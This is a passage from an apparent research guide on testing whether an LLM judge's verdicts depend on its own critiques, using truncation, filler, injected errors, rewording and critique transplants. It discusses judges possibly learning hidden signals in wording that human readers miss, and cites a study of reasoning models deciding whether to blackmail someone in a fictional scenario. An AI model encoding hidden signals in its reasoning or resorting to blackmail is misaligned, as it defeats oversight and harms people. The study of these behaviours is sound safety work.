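| Share of critique kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.1875 |
| Late checkpoint | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.055 |

For the early checkpoint, disagreement is 0.38, 0.30, 0.19, 0.07 and 0. The two end points count half, so the area is 0.25 × (0.19 + 0.30 + 0.19 + 0.07) = 0.1875. For the late checkpoint, the area is 0.25 × (0.06 + 0.09 + 0.05 + 0.02) = 0.055. The area has fallen from 43% to 13% of the two-verdict ceiling.

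Nearly all of the decline in area comes from a drop in how often the judge's verdict without a critique differs from its final one, so the decline doesn't show that the judge now mostly ignores its critiques. The two verdicts differed on 38% of comparisons early in training and on 12% late in training. Dividing each area by that disagreement gives nearly equal values, 0.49 early and 0.46 late. Halfway through the critique, disagreement with the final verdict has fallen by half at the early checkpoint (from 38% to 19%) and by 58% at the late one (from 12% to 5%). These are net figures, since some verdicts may flip in each direction, but they suggest that the critique moves the judge toward its final verdict at about the same pace as before, on far fewer comparisons.

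The example mainly shows that the judge more often reaches the same verdict with or without a critique. Higher accuracy alone can produce this increase in agreement. Suppose the direct verdict is right 75% of the time, the verdict after the critique is right 85% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They then agree on 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 67.5% of comparisons. If training raises the two accuracies to 90% and 92%, agreement rises to 83.6% with no change in how the judge uses its critiques.

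Only the remaining 12% of comparisons can show whether the judge still follows a critique that contradicts its direct verdict. That is 60 comparisons in a test set of 500, so an experimenter who wants a full curve for late checkpoints should start with a large set.

### Removing the critique altogether

Agreement at 0% is worth plotting as a separate curve because much of the area depends on it, and measuring it takes only one extra verdict per comparison. Lanham and colleagues found that it predicted the results of their longer tests well, and they used it alone to compare models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, answers with and without reasoning matched more often for larger models and easier sums. A judge that becomes more capable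 on a fixed set of comparisons may therefore need its critiques less, whatever reward it was trained on.

Several recent studies have asked judges for verdicts without a critique. They mostly report accuracy or consistency, whereas the 0% point requires checking, for each comparison, whether the same judge gives the same verdict with and without its critique. When only two verdicts are possible, they differ exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so the two accuracies still limit how often they can differ. If the accuracies are p and q, and p + q is at least 1, the verdicts differ on a share of comparisons between |p − q| and 2 − p − q.

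*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 judges on the pairs in RewardBench, with thinking mode on and off and each pair shown in both orders. The table gives the reported accuracies for the 4B judge. The last column applies the formula to these accuracies, assuming that every output contained a verdict.

| Category | Thinking off | Thinking on | Verdicts that differ |
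|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 1–9% |
| Chat Hard | 60.1% | 78.8% | 19–61% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 4–28% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% | 19–27% |

At least 91% of verdicts on ordinary chat must be the same with and without thinking, compared with between 73% and 81% on the reasoning pairs. An average over all four categories would depend heavily on how many pairs each contributes, so the 0% point is best reported by type of task. The two modes also used slightly different sampling settings, which may account for a few of the differences. For the smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, thinking raised accuracy on the reasoning pairs from 52% to 70% but hardly helped on Chat Hard or Safety, where accuracy stayed below 50%.

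The pattern is similar for consistency between response orders. When *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* told judges to give only a decision, most became less consistent on easy pairs, whose answers came from six models of very different strength. The effect varied on hard pairs, whose answers all came from one model. Without an explanation, a Qwen3 judge with 30 billion parameters became 52% less stable, while DeepSeek-V3 was about as stable or slightly more so. Writing a critique evidently helps the weaker judge stay consistent on hard pairs, though consistency can't establish whether the critique's content is responsible.

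Writing out reasoning can also make judgements worse. *SLMJury* tested judges on whether a single answer was correct, given a reference solution. They gave a verdict either within 10 tokens or after reasoning for up to 8,192 tokens. Of the 13 judges that could do both, eight were more accurate on mathematics with the quick verdict, and eight were more accurate on general tasks with reasoning. On WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95%. Quick verdicts presumably do better on mathematics because the judge only has to compare a number with the reference. The quick prompt also told judges to look only at the final answer, which could explain some of the advantage. Across all tasks, reasoning lowered Phi-4's accuracy by 2.4 points, so it must have changed at least 2.4% of its verdicts.

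A third arrangement asks for the verdict first and the critique afterwards. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the usual order and with a verdict alone. The judges decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met given criteria, one criterion at a time. Putting the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. In seven of the eight, gpt-oss-120b also rated the critiques as more consistent with the verdicts than in the usual order, even though a critique written after the verdict could not have affected it.

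Zhang and colleagues also used the judges' verdicts as reward for training other models. Verdict-first judges produced the best average score in 12 of 16 settings, with the clearest advantage for the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers suggest that a weaker judge may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it. If so, its verdicts depend on its critiques and are sometimes worse for it, but confirming this would require editing the critiques. The contrast between verdict-first and critique-first judging may be weaker for the other judge, gpt-oss-20b, because that model normally thinks before writing its visible answer.

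These studies remove the critique in different ways, which affects what the 0% point means. An instruction to give only a verdict changes the prompt. Turning thinking off puts some models into a mode that their developers trained separately. Keeping the original prompt and inserting an empty critique matches the other cuts most closely, even if the judge was not trained on empty critiques. An experimenter should use the same method at every checkpoint, and preferably also test a second method at the first and last checkpoints.

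### The filler control

Cutting a critique short changes its format as well as its content. The context is shorter, and the judge has to give its verdict at a point where it would normally still be writing. During reinforcement learning the judge gives its verdicts after complete critiques, so an unfinished one may become more unusual for it as training continues. The flip rate after a cut could then rise even if the critique's content mattered less.

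The filler control holds the format fixed. In one version of a 200-token critique, the experimenter keeps the first 100 tokens. In the other, the experimenter replaces them with 100 tokens of neutral text. In both, the experimenter deletes the second half and forces a verdict at the same point, keeping the length and prefix the same. The content contrast is the flip rate with filler minus the flip rate with the real first half. It measures how much the words in the first half helped the judge reach its original verdict.

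Here is an invented case where the control changes the conclusion:

| Flip rate | First half kept | First half replaced by filler | Content contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 20% | 38% | 18 points |
| Late checkpoint | 20% | 23% | 3 points |

Truncation alone would give a flat line at 20%, as if nothing had changed. The control shows that the content of the critique's first half had a substantial effect early in training and very little later. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) compared complete, truncated and filler-replaced reasoning in a model that decides whether to speak in a conversation, and found that truncation alone overstated how much the decision depended on the reasoning's content.

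A small contrast in the first half doesn't rule out a large one in the second, because the judge may have learned to begin with general remarks and put its real analysis at the end. To check, the experimenter can compare two versions of the critique, one with only the first half replaced by filler and one with both halves replaced. Both versions have 200 tokens and differ only in the second half. This works less well when the second half refers back to points the filler replaced, as in "the error noted above".

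The experimenter can also use filler to measure the effect of format directly, by comparing the verdict after an empty critique with the verdict after 200 tokens of filler. If the two verdicts differ on 15% of comparisons and the noise floor is 3%, the added length and the filler itself are changing verdicts, even though the filler contains no argument about the responses.

Lanham and colleagues also used filler, to test whether a longer text helps just by giving the model more computation. They replaced the reasoning with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning sample for each question. The dots did not raise accuracy on any task. On TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, accuracy dropped slightly with longer strings, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text. A judge trained by reinforcement learning might use the extra computation differently, so the comparison is worth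 repeating at each checkpoint.

The drop also shows that filler is hard to choose. Dots have no content but look strange. Ordinary sentences look more natural, but "Both responses address the request" suggests that they are equally good. Sentences that mention neither response, such as general remarks about how comparisons work, are probably safest. Since Garcia found that even an innocuous placeholder could change a model's answers, it is sensible to use at least two kinds of filler, match their length in tokens, and rely on a contrast only if it appears with each.

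## Injecting errors and rewording

If a verdict depends on the critique, a false critique should be able to mislead the judge. Injecting an error tests this by replacing one of the judge's sentences with a false statement, which leaves the length and format almost unchanged. Cutting text can't test it, because the remaining sentences are still the judge's own. Some verdicts will change just because the text is different, so the experimenter also needs to reword a sentence without changing its meaning, as a comparison.

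### The injected-error test

Lanham and colleagues had a second language model rewrite one sentence of their model's reasoning to include a mistake. They replaced the original sentence with the mistaken one, deleted everything after it and let the first model continue to an answer. In the Huhulian problem, the mistake changed the share of television owners with at least four sets from 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 20% of 30% as 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

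The error-injection test used the same area measure as the truncation test, calculated from how often the answer changed after a mistake at each position. The area was 0.52 on AQuA, 0.31 on LogiQA and 0.07 on ARC Easy, with the other five tasks between 0.11 and 0.23. The order of the tasks was nearly the same as under truncation, but each area was 0.05 to 0.11 larger. Some of the increase may be noise, because the model generated the rest of its reasoning again and could have reached a different answer even without a mistake. The figures describe one model from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest, but later studies have adapted the design.

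An invented comparison shows how it works for a judge. The prompt asks for the cheapest way to buy 24 pens when a single pen costs £1.20 and a pack of ten costs £9. Response A suggests two packs and four single pens. Response B suggests three packs and adds advice on storing the six spare pens. After the experimenter has removed any statement of the winner, the judge's critique reads:

> The user cares about the total price and has no use for spare pens. Response A buys two packs and four single pens for £22.80. Response B buys three packs for £27 and gives storage advice that the user did not ask for.

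The judge chose A. The experimenter changes £22.80 to £28.20, so that A appears to cost more than B. The experimenter can then continue in two ways.

In the continuing version, the experimenter deletes the last two sentences and lets the judge continue writing. The judge may write that B is cheaper at £27 and choose B, or write "Actually, £18 plus £4.80 is £22.80" and choose A. This version measures how an error affects everything the judge does afterwards, including any further reasoning. It is close to normal use, but the judge can correct the error.

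In the frozen version, the experimenter keeps the last two sentences and forces a verdict straight after them. This measures how much the verdict depends on one statement in a finished critique. The results are easier to compare between checkpoints because the two texts differ in a single place. But the remaining sentences must not contradict the error. If the critique later mentioned that A saves £4.20, the judge could rely on that. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), a study of models that check mathematical solutions, replaces every occurrence of the correct answer with the same wrong number in one of its edits. An error injected into a critique should likewise be repeated wherever the original fact appears.

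The frozen version seems better for the main curve, with the continuing version run on a subset, partly because an error's effect in the continuing version depends on how much text would normally follow it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, injected errors into the reasoning of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and let it continue. The model followed the error to a wrong answer 19.7% of the time when one or two steps remained and 41.0% when nine or more did. If critiques grow longer during training, an error placed halfway through will have more text after it at late checkpoints.

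In both versions the edited critique has to stay in the judge's own turn. In an example from *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), a model corrects the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when it appears in a user's message but not when it appears in the model's own answer. An experimenter who pastes the critique into a new prompt may therefore measure how the judge treats other people's claims rather than its own.

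### Kinds of error

The table applies four kinds of error to the critique about pens, one at a time.

| Kind of error | Edited sentence | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| False claim about a response | "Response A buys two packs and no single pens, which leaves the user four short." | Yes, A no longer supplies 24 pens |
| Flaw assigned to the wrong response | "Response A also gives advice on storage that the user did not ask for." | No, A is still cheaper |
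| Wrong calculation | "Response A buys two packs and four single pens, which comes to £28.20." | Yes, A now costs more than B |
| Reversed criterion | "The user would like some spare pens and does not mind the total price." | Yes, only B provides spares |

The type of error doesn't determine whether it should change the verdict. Moving the storage advice to A would be decisive if both responses had given the same price, while a wrong total of £23.80 would still leave A cheaper and so shouldn't change the verdict. The £23.80 edit is a useful extra control because it differs from the £28.20 edit only in whether it should change the verdict. If both edits flip the verdict equally often, the judge is reacting to a wrong number without comparing the prices.

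An error also has to concern something that determines the answer to the task. In Jia and Mu's experiment, numerical errors misled Gemma on 64.5% of attempts at multistep arithmetic, compared with 18.6% for verbal errors such as a false analogy. On tasks about logical expressions and counting objects, numerical errors misled it slightly less often than verbal ones. Task difficulty mattered far more than error type overall, so it makes sense to compare error types within one difficulty group. *Project Ariadne* (2026) uses different categories, including logic flips, fact reversals, premise negations and causal inversions, but these were designed for chains of reasoning and don't cover a flaw that belongs to the other response.

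Reversed criteria need particular care because a judge may not follow them even in its instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept 1,000 health conversations and their responses fixed and reversed the meaning of the grading criterion. Every verdict should have reversed, but only 16.8% of pairs did with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty despite a manual check. Still, a judge that keeps its verdict when its critique contains a reversed criterion may be insensitive to criteria wherever they appear, not just in the critique.

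No published study appears to have injected errors into a judge's own critiques of two responses. Tapwal and colleagues, for example, changed labels in the input instead. The closest analogue is *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026), which uses tasks where a fixed rule connects the intermediate text to the decision. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight weighted statements as true or false and then giving a score. Flipping one of these marks implies exactly one new score, so it is clear how the edit should change the decision.

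Somov and colleagues tested 12 models on four such tasks. On three of them, the share of cases where the decision matched the intermediate text both before and after the edit was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower than the share where it matched before the edit. The largest drop came when models traced a short program step by step and then predicted its output. Qwen3-235B's prediction matched its own trace 74% of the time but matched an edited trace only 17% of the time, presumably because the model could work out the output from the program. The gap largely disappeared when an external tool calculated the decision from the text. Some of the failures may therefore have been calculation errors, and a judge could similarly accept a false statement but fail to work out what follows from it. The same kind of test could be run on comparisons if the judge awarded points for each criterion and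 picked the response with the higher total.

### Checking the edits

An edit is useful only if it is plausible, favours the response that originally lost, and doesn't name a winner. The editing model will not always produce one. Lanham and colleagues estimated that up to 20% of their edits did not contain a plausible mistake.

For plausibility, Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, offer a good model. They collected 450 solutions to mathematics problems in which human annotators had approved every step. In each one they replaced a single step, between 30% and 90% of the way through, with a version that sounded natural but did not follow from the steps before it. Their prompt showed the editing model those earlier steps and suggested changes such as flipping a comparison, swapping two quantities or applying the wrong rule. Three other models then judged whether the edited step followed,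 and Mittal and Arike repeated the question with the original step:

| Checking model | Flagged the edited step | Flagged the original step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 71.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 65.1 points |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 81.6 points |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most errors partly because it also objected to many correct steps. A model that checks critiques therefore needs to be tested on unedited sentences too. It should also assess one sentence at a time, since the three models reported an error in 40% to 55% of the flawless solutions when Mittal and Arike asked them to search the whole text. All three caught 79.8% of the edited steps, which suggests that most of the edits were real errors and that a capable judge would notice many errors of this kind.

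Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, checked more carefully whether an edit should change the answer. They had OpenAI's o3 write misleading reasoning for seven tasks, including deciding whether to accept or reject a research paper. GPT-5 then checked that each text was coherent, that its flaw was subtle enough to fool a non-expert, and that it would lead a reader to one particular wrong answer. They discarded 1,313 of 8,499 items, about 15%. They also counted only cases where the injected reasoning supported a different conclusion from the model's own, because an unchanged answer would otherwise be uninformative.

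The experimenter can check whether an injected error reverses a critique's conclusion by showing the critique to a separate model, without the two responses, and asking which response the critique favours. The model should pick the original winner before the edit and the other response afterwards. If it still picks the original winner after the edit, the error is too weak or another sentence in the critique contradicts it.

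The edited critique must not name a winner, so the experimenter must run the same search on it as on the original. One of Jia and Mu's error types is a confident assertion of a wrong answer, such as "the answer is clearly (B) Golgi apparatus". The equivalent in a critique, "Response B is clearly better", would only test whether the judge copies a stated conclusion.

Critiques change during training, and a decisive error may be harder to insert into some than into others. A report of each checkpoint's flip rate should therefore include the share of edits that passed the checks. It is also worth recalculating the flip-rate curve using only the comparisons that have a valid edit at every checkpoint.

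### When the judge catches the error

The judge still has both responses in its context when it reads the false sentence, so it can add up the price in Response A again and keep its verdict. A judge that does this isn't ignoring its critique, since it had to read the sentence to find the mistake. But its verdict is the same as if it had ignored the critique, so the flip rate can't distinguish the two cases.

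Jia and Mu's results show how much models differ in how often they follow an injected error. They used only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so a wrong answer after the edit usually meant that the model had followed the error. The table gives the share of wrong answers on school mathematics (GSM8K), exam questions (MMLU) and a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

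| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The third model learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning. Jia and Mu attribute the third model's low rates to a habit of checking its own work, although they also filtered its samples differently. Reinforcement learning might give a judge the same habit, as it apparently did with J1. If the flip rate under injected errors falls during training, the judge may depend less on its critiques, or it may have become better at catching the errors.

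Counting explicit corrections in the continuing version helps only a little. Jia and Mu asked a model to sort Gemma's recoveries into silent and explicit ones, and the share labelled silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on the instructions. A model can also correct an error without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) injected arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the thinking text of several models. On GSM8K problems, the DeepSeek-R1 models they tested reached a wrong conclusion in their thinking but gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. The pattern persisted when the researchers hid the question, which suggests that the models hadn't just solved the problem again.

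Models seem to recover less often from their own mistakes than from injected ones. Without injected errors, the 8-billion-parameter R1 model's thinking ended in a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of GSM8K problems, and its final answer was right on only about one in nine of these. These were presumably the problems it found hardest, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but injected errors may still make a judge look more resistant to false statements than it is in ordinary use. Smaller models can struggle to recover even when the error's location is known. With that information, the four open models in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) still solved fewer than 40% of problems after an error in their reasoning.

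One way to tell whether a judge has rejected an injected error or ignored its critique is to vary how hard the errors are to check. The judge can refute "Response A buys no single pens" by looking at one line of the response. Refuting a wrong product of two four-digit numbers takes a calculation that most models can't do reliably without writing it out. A judge that checks its critique should reject the first error more often than the second, while a judge that ignores its critique should resist both equally.

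The experimenter can also correct real mistakes in a critique, because a careful judge has no reason to reject a true statement. If the verdict and the direct verdict are both wrong, and replacing an error in the critique with the truth makes the verdict right, the judge has used the new sentence. If the direct verdict were already right, the judge might just be falling back on it. Somov and colleagues tried both kinds of edit and found that most models followed corrupting edits more often than correcting ones. Corrections therefore need a separate curve, and if the judge improves, there will be fewer mistakes to correct at late checkpoints.

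### Rewording

Lanham and colleagues introduced rewording to test whether a model's choice of words encodes information that affects its answer but that a human reader can't see. Rewording should destroy any such code and keep the meaning. They asked a language model to convey "exactly the same information" in different words, and withheld the question so that this model couldn't steer the text towards the right answer. They reworded only the first part of the reasoning, because the end usually states the answer, then let the original model continue and answer.

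On almost all tasks, accuracy was nearly the same with the reworded text as with the original, so the exact wording was probably not what made the reasoning useful, at least for that model.

Their published example also shows how rewording can change the meaning. The original text concludes that the only similarity between light and sound is that both are waves. The reworded version says both are waves but "differ in many fundamental ways", which no longer rules out other similarities. If rewording a critique changed its meaning like this, the verdict could justifiably change too.

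A checking model should therefore see the original and the reworded text side by side, as another of Mittal and Arike's experiments suggests. They deleted 70% of the middle steps from their solutions and asked GPT-4.1 to rate how complete the reasoning was from 0 to 4. It gave an average of 2.95 when it saw only the shortened text, but 2.17 when it also saw the original and a list of the missing steps. The test for decisive errors is useful here too, because the separate model should favour the same response before and after rewording.

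In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) compared models before and after fine-tuning by rewording their reasoning. They treat an unchanged answer after rewording as a sign of faithful reasoning, whereas an unchanged answer after truncation counts against it. But a model that ignores its reasoning will also keep its answer after rewording, so the rewording test is informative only if the same model changes its answer when the meaning of the reasoning changes.

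### The content contrast

Combining the two edits solves this problem. For each checkpoint,

content contrast = flip rate under injected errors − flip rate under rewording.

The second term estimates how often the verdict changes because of unfamiliar phrasing, the disturbance of an edit, or noise. The difference estimates how often it changes because of the false content. The two edits should be as similar as possible, and the simplest way to achieve this is to put the error into the reworded sentence. For the critique about pens, this gives three versions:

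- Original: "Response A buys two packs and four single pens, which comes to £22.80."
- Reworded: "With two packs plus four pens bought singly, Response A's total is £22.80."
- Reworded with an error: "With two packs plus four pens bought singly, Response A's total is £28.20."

Suppose the judge's margin in favour of A is 3.0 with the original sentence, 2.7 with the reworded one and −0.8 with the error. A's share of the probability falls from 95% to 94% and then to 31%. Rewording lowers the margin by 0.3 and the false price lowers it by a further 3.5, so nearly all of the effect comes from the false price. *LIFT* (2025), a method for training models to reason more faithfully, scores a replaced step in a similar way, by how far the log-probability of the original answer falls.

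Over a whole set of comparisons, the contrast can fall for quite different reasons. In this invented example, two training runs start from the same judge:

| Flip rate | Injected errors | Rewording | Content contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both runs, early checkpoint | 34% | 6% | 28 points |
| First run, late checkpoint | 14% | 6% | 8 points |
| Second run, late checkpoint | 34% | 26% | 8 points |

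In the first run, false statements mislead the judge less often than before, so it either depends less on its critiques or checks them better. In the second run, edits change as many verdicts as they did at the start, but most of those verdicts would now change even if the edit preserved the meaning. The two runs would look identical in a plot that showed only the contrast between the flip rates, so each rate needs its own curve.

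Noise shrinks the contrast even though it is present in both flip rates. Suppose an edit either fully reverses the judge's preference or leaves it unchanged, and let t be the share of comparisons where it reverses. With a noise floor of ε, the expected flip rate is ε + t(1 − 2ε). Subtracting one rate from the other cancels the added ε, but the difference in t is still multiplied by 1 − 2ε. A true difference of 30 points appears as 21 points with a floor of 15% and as nearly 29 points with a floor of 2%. A judge that merely becomes more decisive during training will therefore seem to use its critiques more. Dividing the contrast by 1 − 2ε corrects for this on average, but comparisons that the judge finds close remain a problem. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on some questions and changed it 46% of the time on others. With a floor of 46%, the factor is only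 0.08, so such questions can add almost nothing to the contrast.

#### If rewording changes more verdicts during training

A rising flip rate under rewording could mean that the judge has begun to rely on a code of the kind Lanham and colleagues looked for. The verdict would then depend on the critique's wording, but perhaps not on its stated reasons. GRPO reinforces every word of a sample that ends in a right verdict, so a stock phrase can become a signal. For example, a judge might come to write "solid" about the response it is going to choose and "adequate" about the other. Replacing both words with "good" would remove information the verdict depends on, though a person reading the critique would hardly notice the difference.

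The extra flips may have less worrying explanations. Reinforcement learning may narrow the judge's style until a fixed editing model's sentences look out of place, or critiques may become so technical that rewording damages their meaning. A larger share of close calls would also raise the flip rate, so the rate should be reported next to the noise floor. The experimenter can show the editing model some of the checkpoint's own critiques and ask it to match their style. If the extra flips disappear, unfamiliar phrasing is a likely cause, although matching the style may also bring back the stock phrases. A more direct test is to find phrases that have become more common during training and swap them between the critique's comments on the two responses, changing nothing else. If swapping "solid" and "adequate" often reverses the verdict at late checkpoints but not at step 0, the judge has learned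 to treat those words as a signal.

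## Moving critiques between comparisons

An editing model writes the injected errors and rewordings, so the results of those tests depend partly on how well that model writes. A transplant instead uses whole critiques that the judge wrote. The experimenter moves a critique from one comparison (the donor) to another (the recipient).

In the insertion version of the test, the judge reads the recipient's prompt and responses, followed by the donor's critique, and gives a verdict. This measures whether the verdict depends on the critique. The pairing version uses verdicts and critiques the judge has already produced. The experimenter mixes the critique the judge wrote for one comparison with critiques from several donors, attaches them all to that comparison's verdict, and asks an outside reader to pick out the original. With k critiques to choose from, guessing succeeds 1/k of the time. If the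 reader does little better than that, the judge's critiques have become interchangeable.

No published study appears to have moved critiques between a judge's comparisons. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) moved judges' internal activations instead. It ran each item with the two answers swapped, copied activations from that run into the run with the original order, and recorded whether the verdict changed. The evidence on moving text comes from related experiments on judges and from models that do other tasks, and it is more useful for designing the test than for predicting the result.

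### Four kinds of critique

In the comparison about buying 24 pens, Response A costs £22.80 and Response B costs £27. Suppose the judge's direct verdict is A. The experimenter can give the judge a critique of this comparison (its own) or a critique of a comparison about ferry tickets (foreign). Either critique can favour or oppose the direct verdict.

| | Favours A | Favours B |
|---|---|---|
| Own | "Response A supplies all 24 pens and costs £4.20 less." | "Response B pays 90p for every pen, while Response A pays £1.20 for four of its pens." |
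| Foreign | "Response A includes the booking fee, which Response B forgets." | "Response A forgets the booking fee, which Response B includes." |

The critiques that favour B are the test, because a judge whose verdicts don't depend on them will keep choosing A. The critiques that favour A are controls. They should not change the verdict, so any changes seen with them come from noise or from the disruptive effect of unexpected text.

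These invented results show how often the verdict after each kind of critique differs from the direct verdict:

| Critique | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Own, opposing | 70% | 30% |
| Foreign, opposing | 55% | 28% |
| Own, favouring | 4% | 3% |
| Foreign, favouring | 6% | 4% |

A critique about booking fees contains no information about pens. It can give the judge only a preference, because it still criticises one label and praises the other after the experimenter has removed any sentence that names the winner. The 55% is therefore mostly due to the judge following a stated preference. The judge's own opposing critique also states a preference, but its reasons fit the comparison. The gap between the two rates, 15 points early in training and 2 points late in training, is the part due to content that fits.

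The rate at which the judge follows its own opposing critiques fell by 40 points. Lower obedience accounts for 27 of those points, and the smaller effect of having content that fits the comparison accounts for the other 13. At the late checkpoint the judge still follows 30% of its own opposing critiques, but it would follow an unrelated critique, such as one about ferry tickets, almost as often. Subtracting the favouring rates to correct for disturbance gives gaps of 17 points at the early checkpoint and 3 at the late one, which doesn't change the conclusion.

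Judges can respond strongly to a preference stated without reasons. In *Jagged Judges*, nine frontier models classified single items, and the user then challenged their verdicts. A claim that three independent reviewers disagreed changed 32.3% of two-option verdicts on the first turn, while a counterargument changed 19.4%. We can't assume these rates apply to critiques, because the study chose borderline items and a judge may treat a user's objection differently from text in its own turn.

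#### A classifier that needed explanations but not their content

*NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) contains the closest published equivalent of the insertion test. Its system decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. It generates an explanation for each of the three labels, and a second model then reads the sentences and explanations and picks a label. Kumar and Talukdar tested this second model without explanations and with explanations of the same type from other sentence pairs. They compared ordinary training with training that included mismatched explanations as negative examples.

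| Training | Own explanations | No explanations | Other pairs' explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 33.8% | 88.1% |
| With mismatched examples | 91.3% | 33.8% | 35.3% |

Without explanations, accuracy fell to roughly chance, as the design guaranteed, because the model couldn't tell the labels apart without them. This drop looks like complete dependence, but after ordinary training, explanations of unrelated sentences worked almost as well as the right ones, which deleting the explanations could not have revealed. Kumar and Talukdar suggest that the model recognised the typical form of, say, a contradiction explanation, and then checked the sentences for a contradiction itself.

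The second row shows that training can make a model depend on whether an explanation fits. But that training explicitly required the model to score matching explanations above mismatched ones, and a verdict-only reward includes no such requirement.

Some models even learn well from text that belongs to other problems. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained models to solve mazes after shuffling the written search steps between problems. On one type of maze, the model trained on shuffled steps reached 95.4% accuracy, against 62.1% for the normally trained model. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating such text as reasoning, reports that reinforcement learning on the solutions improved accuracy even for models trained on shuffled steps, while their steps remained mostly invalid. On grade-school mathematics, however, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that a model trained on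 swapped steps fell far behind correctly trained models as problems required more operations. A judge might likewise handle easy comparisons with critiques taken from other comparisons but need matching critiques for hard ones. This is another reason to report the gap by difficulty.

### Choosing donors

The donor's critique should come from the same checkpoint as the judge that reads it, and should match the recipient's own critique in topic, length and everything else except whether it fits the comparison. A critique of a poem is too easy to reject in a mathematics comparison, while one about buying 24 pencils might fit the pens comparison by accident. To guard against this, a fixed checking model can confirm that at least one of the donor critique's specific claims is false for the recipient.

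The named position must also match. If the direct verdict is A, an opposing donor must already favour the response labelled B. Swapping the labels inside a critique is riskier, because the edit can easily miss a phrase such as "the former" or "the first answer". *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), which had a model rate judges' reasons, avoided this problem by rating only reasons written for the original order, so that "Answer A" referred to the same answer for both judge and rater.

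Differences in critique strength are easier to overlook. When a judge that prefers A writes a critique favouring B, it often has only minor points to make. A donor critique favouring B usually comes from a comparison where B looked clearly better, so it may describe a serious error. Foreign critiques could then change more verdicts than the judge's own, making the gap negative even if the judge's verdicts depend on whether a critique fits the responses. One solution is to have a separate model rate how strongly each critique favours one side, without seeing the responses, and match donors on that score. Using several donors for each recipient also reduces the influence of an unusually forceful one.

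Even a well-matched foreign critique is text that the judge probably wouldn't have written at that point. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how much this matters in reasoning models that decide whether to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop. Sentences taken from other samples of the same model's reasoning had little effect on the blackmail rate. The effect was much larger when the model itself generated sentences with these meanings at the same point, reducing the rate by up to 100%.

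The gap between own and foreign critiques may partly come from the judge's reaction to unfamiliar text. A reworded version of the judge's own opposing critique can help isolate this effect, because it still fits the comparison but has unfamiliar phrasing. If the reworded critique reverses 68% of verdicts, the original 70% and the foreign critique 55%, phrasing explains little of the gap. The problem may also be smaller for judges that must give a verdict right after the critique, because they can't keep writing after the inserted text and abandon its idea, as the models in *Thought Branches* could.

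### Obtaining an opposing critique of the same comparison

On some comparisons, the judge's ordinary verdict already differs from its direct verdict, so its ordinary critique opposes the direct verdict. For the rest, the experimenter has to find or produce an opposing critique. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024), which trains a judge on pairs of opposing judgements, uses two methods that would work here. It samples repeatedly from the same prompt and sorts the judgements by verdict. It also adds a hint to the prompt, pointing to either the right or the wrong response.

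Repeated sampling keeps the text natural but requires more samples as the judge grows more decisive. If a judge writes an opposing critique with probability p, the chance of finding at least one in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Ten samples give an 89% chance when p is 20%, but fifty samples give only a 64% chance when p is 2%.

Sampling does not fail at random to find opposing critiques, so late checkpoints are hard to compare with early ones. Suppose opposing critiques reverse the verdict in 80% of close comparisons and 20% of clear ones at every checkpoint. If sampling finds such critiques for equal numbers of close and clear comparisons early in training, the overall reversal rate is 50%. If it later finds them only for close comparisons, the rate rises to 80%, although the judge's behavior on each kind of comparison has not changed. The same selection could hide a real decline in dependence.

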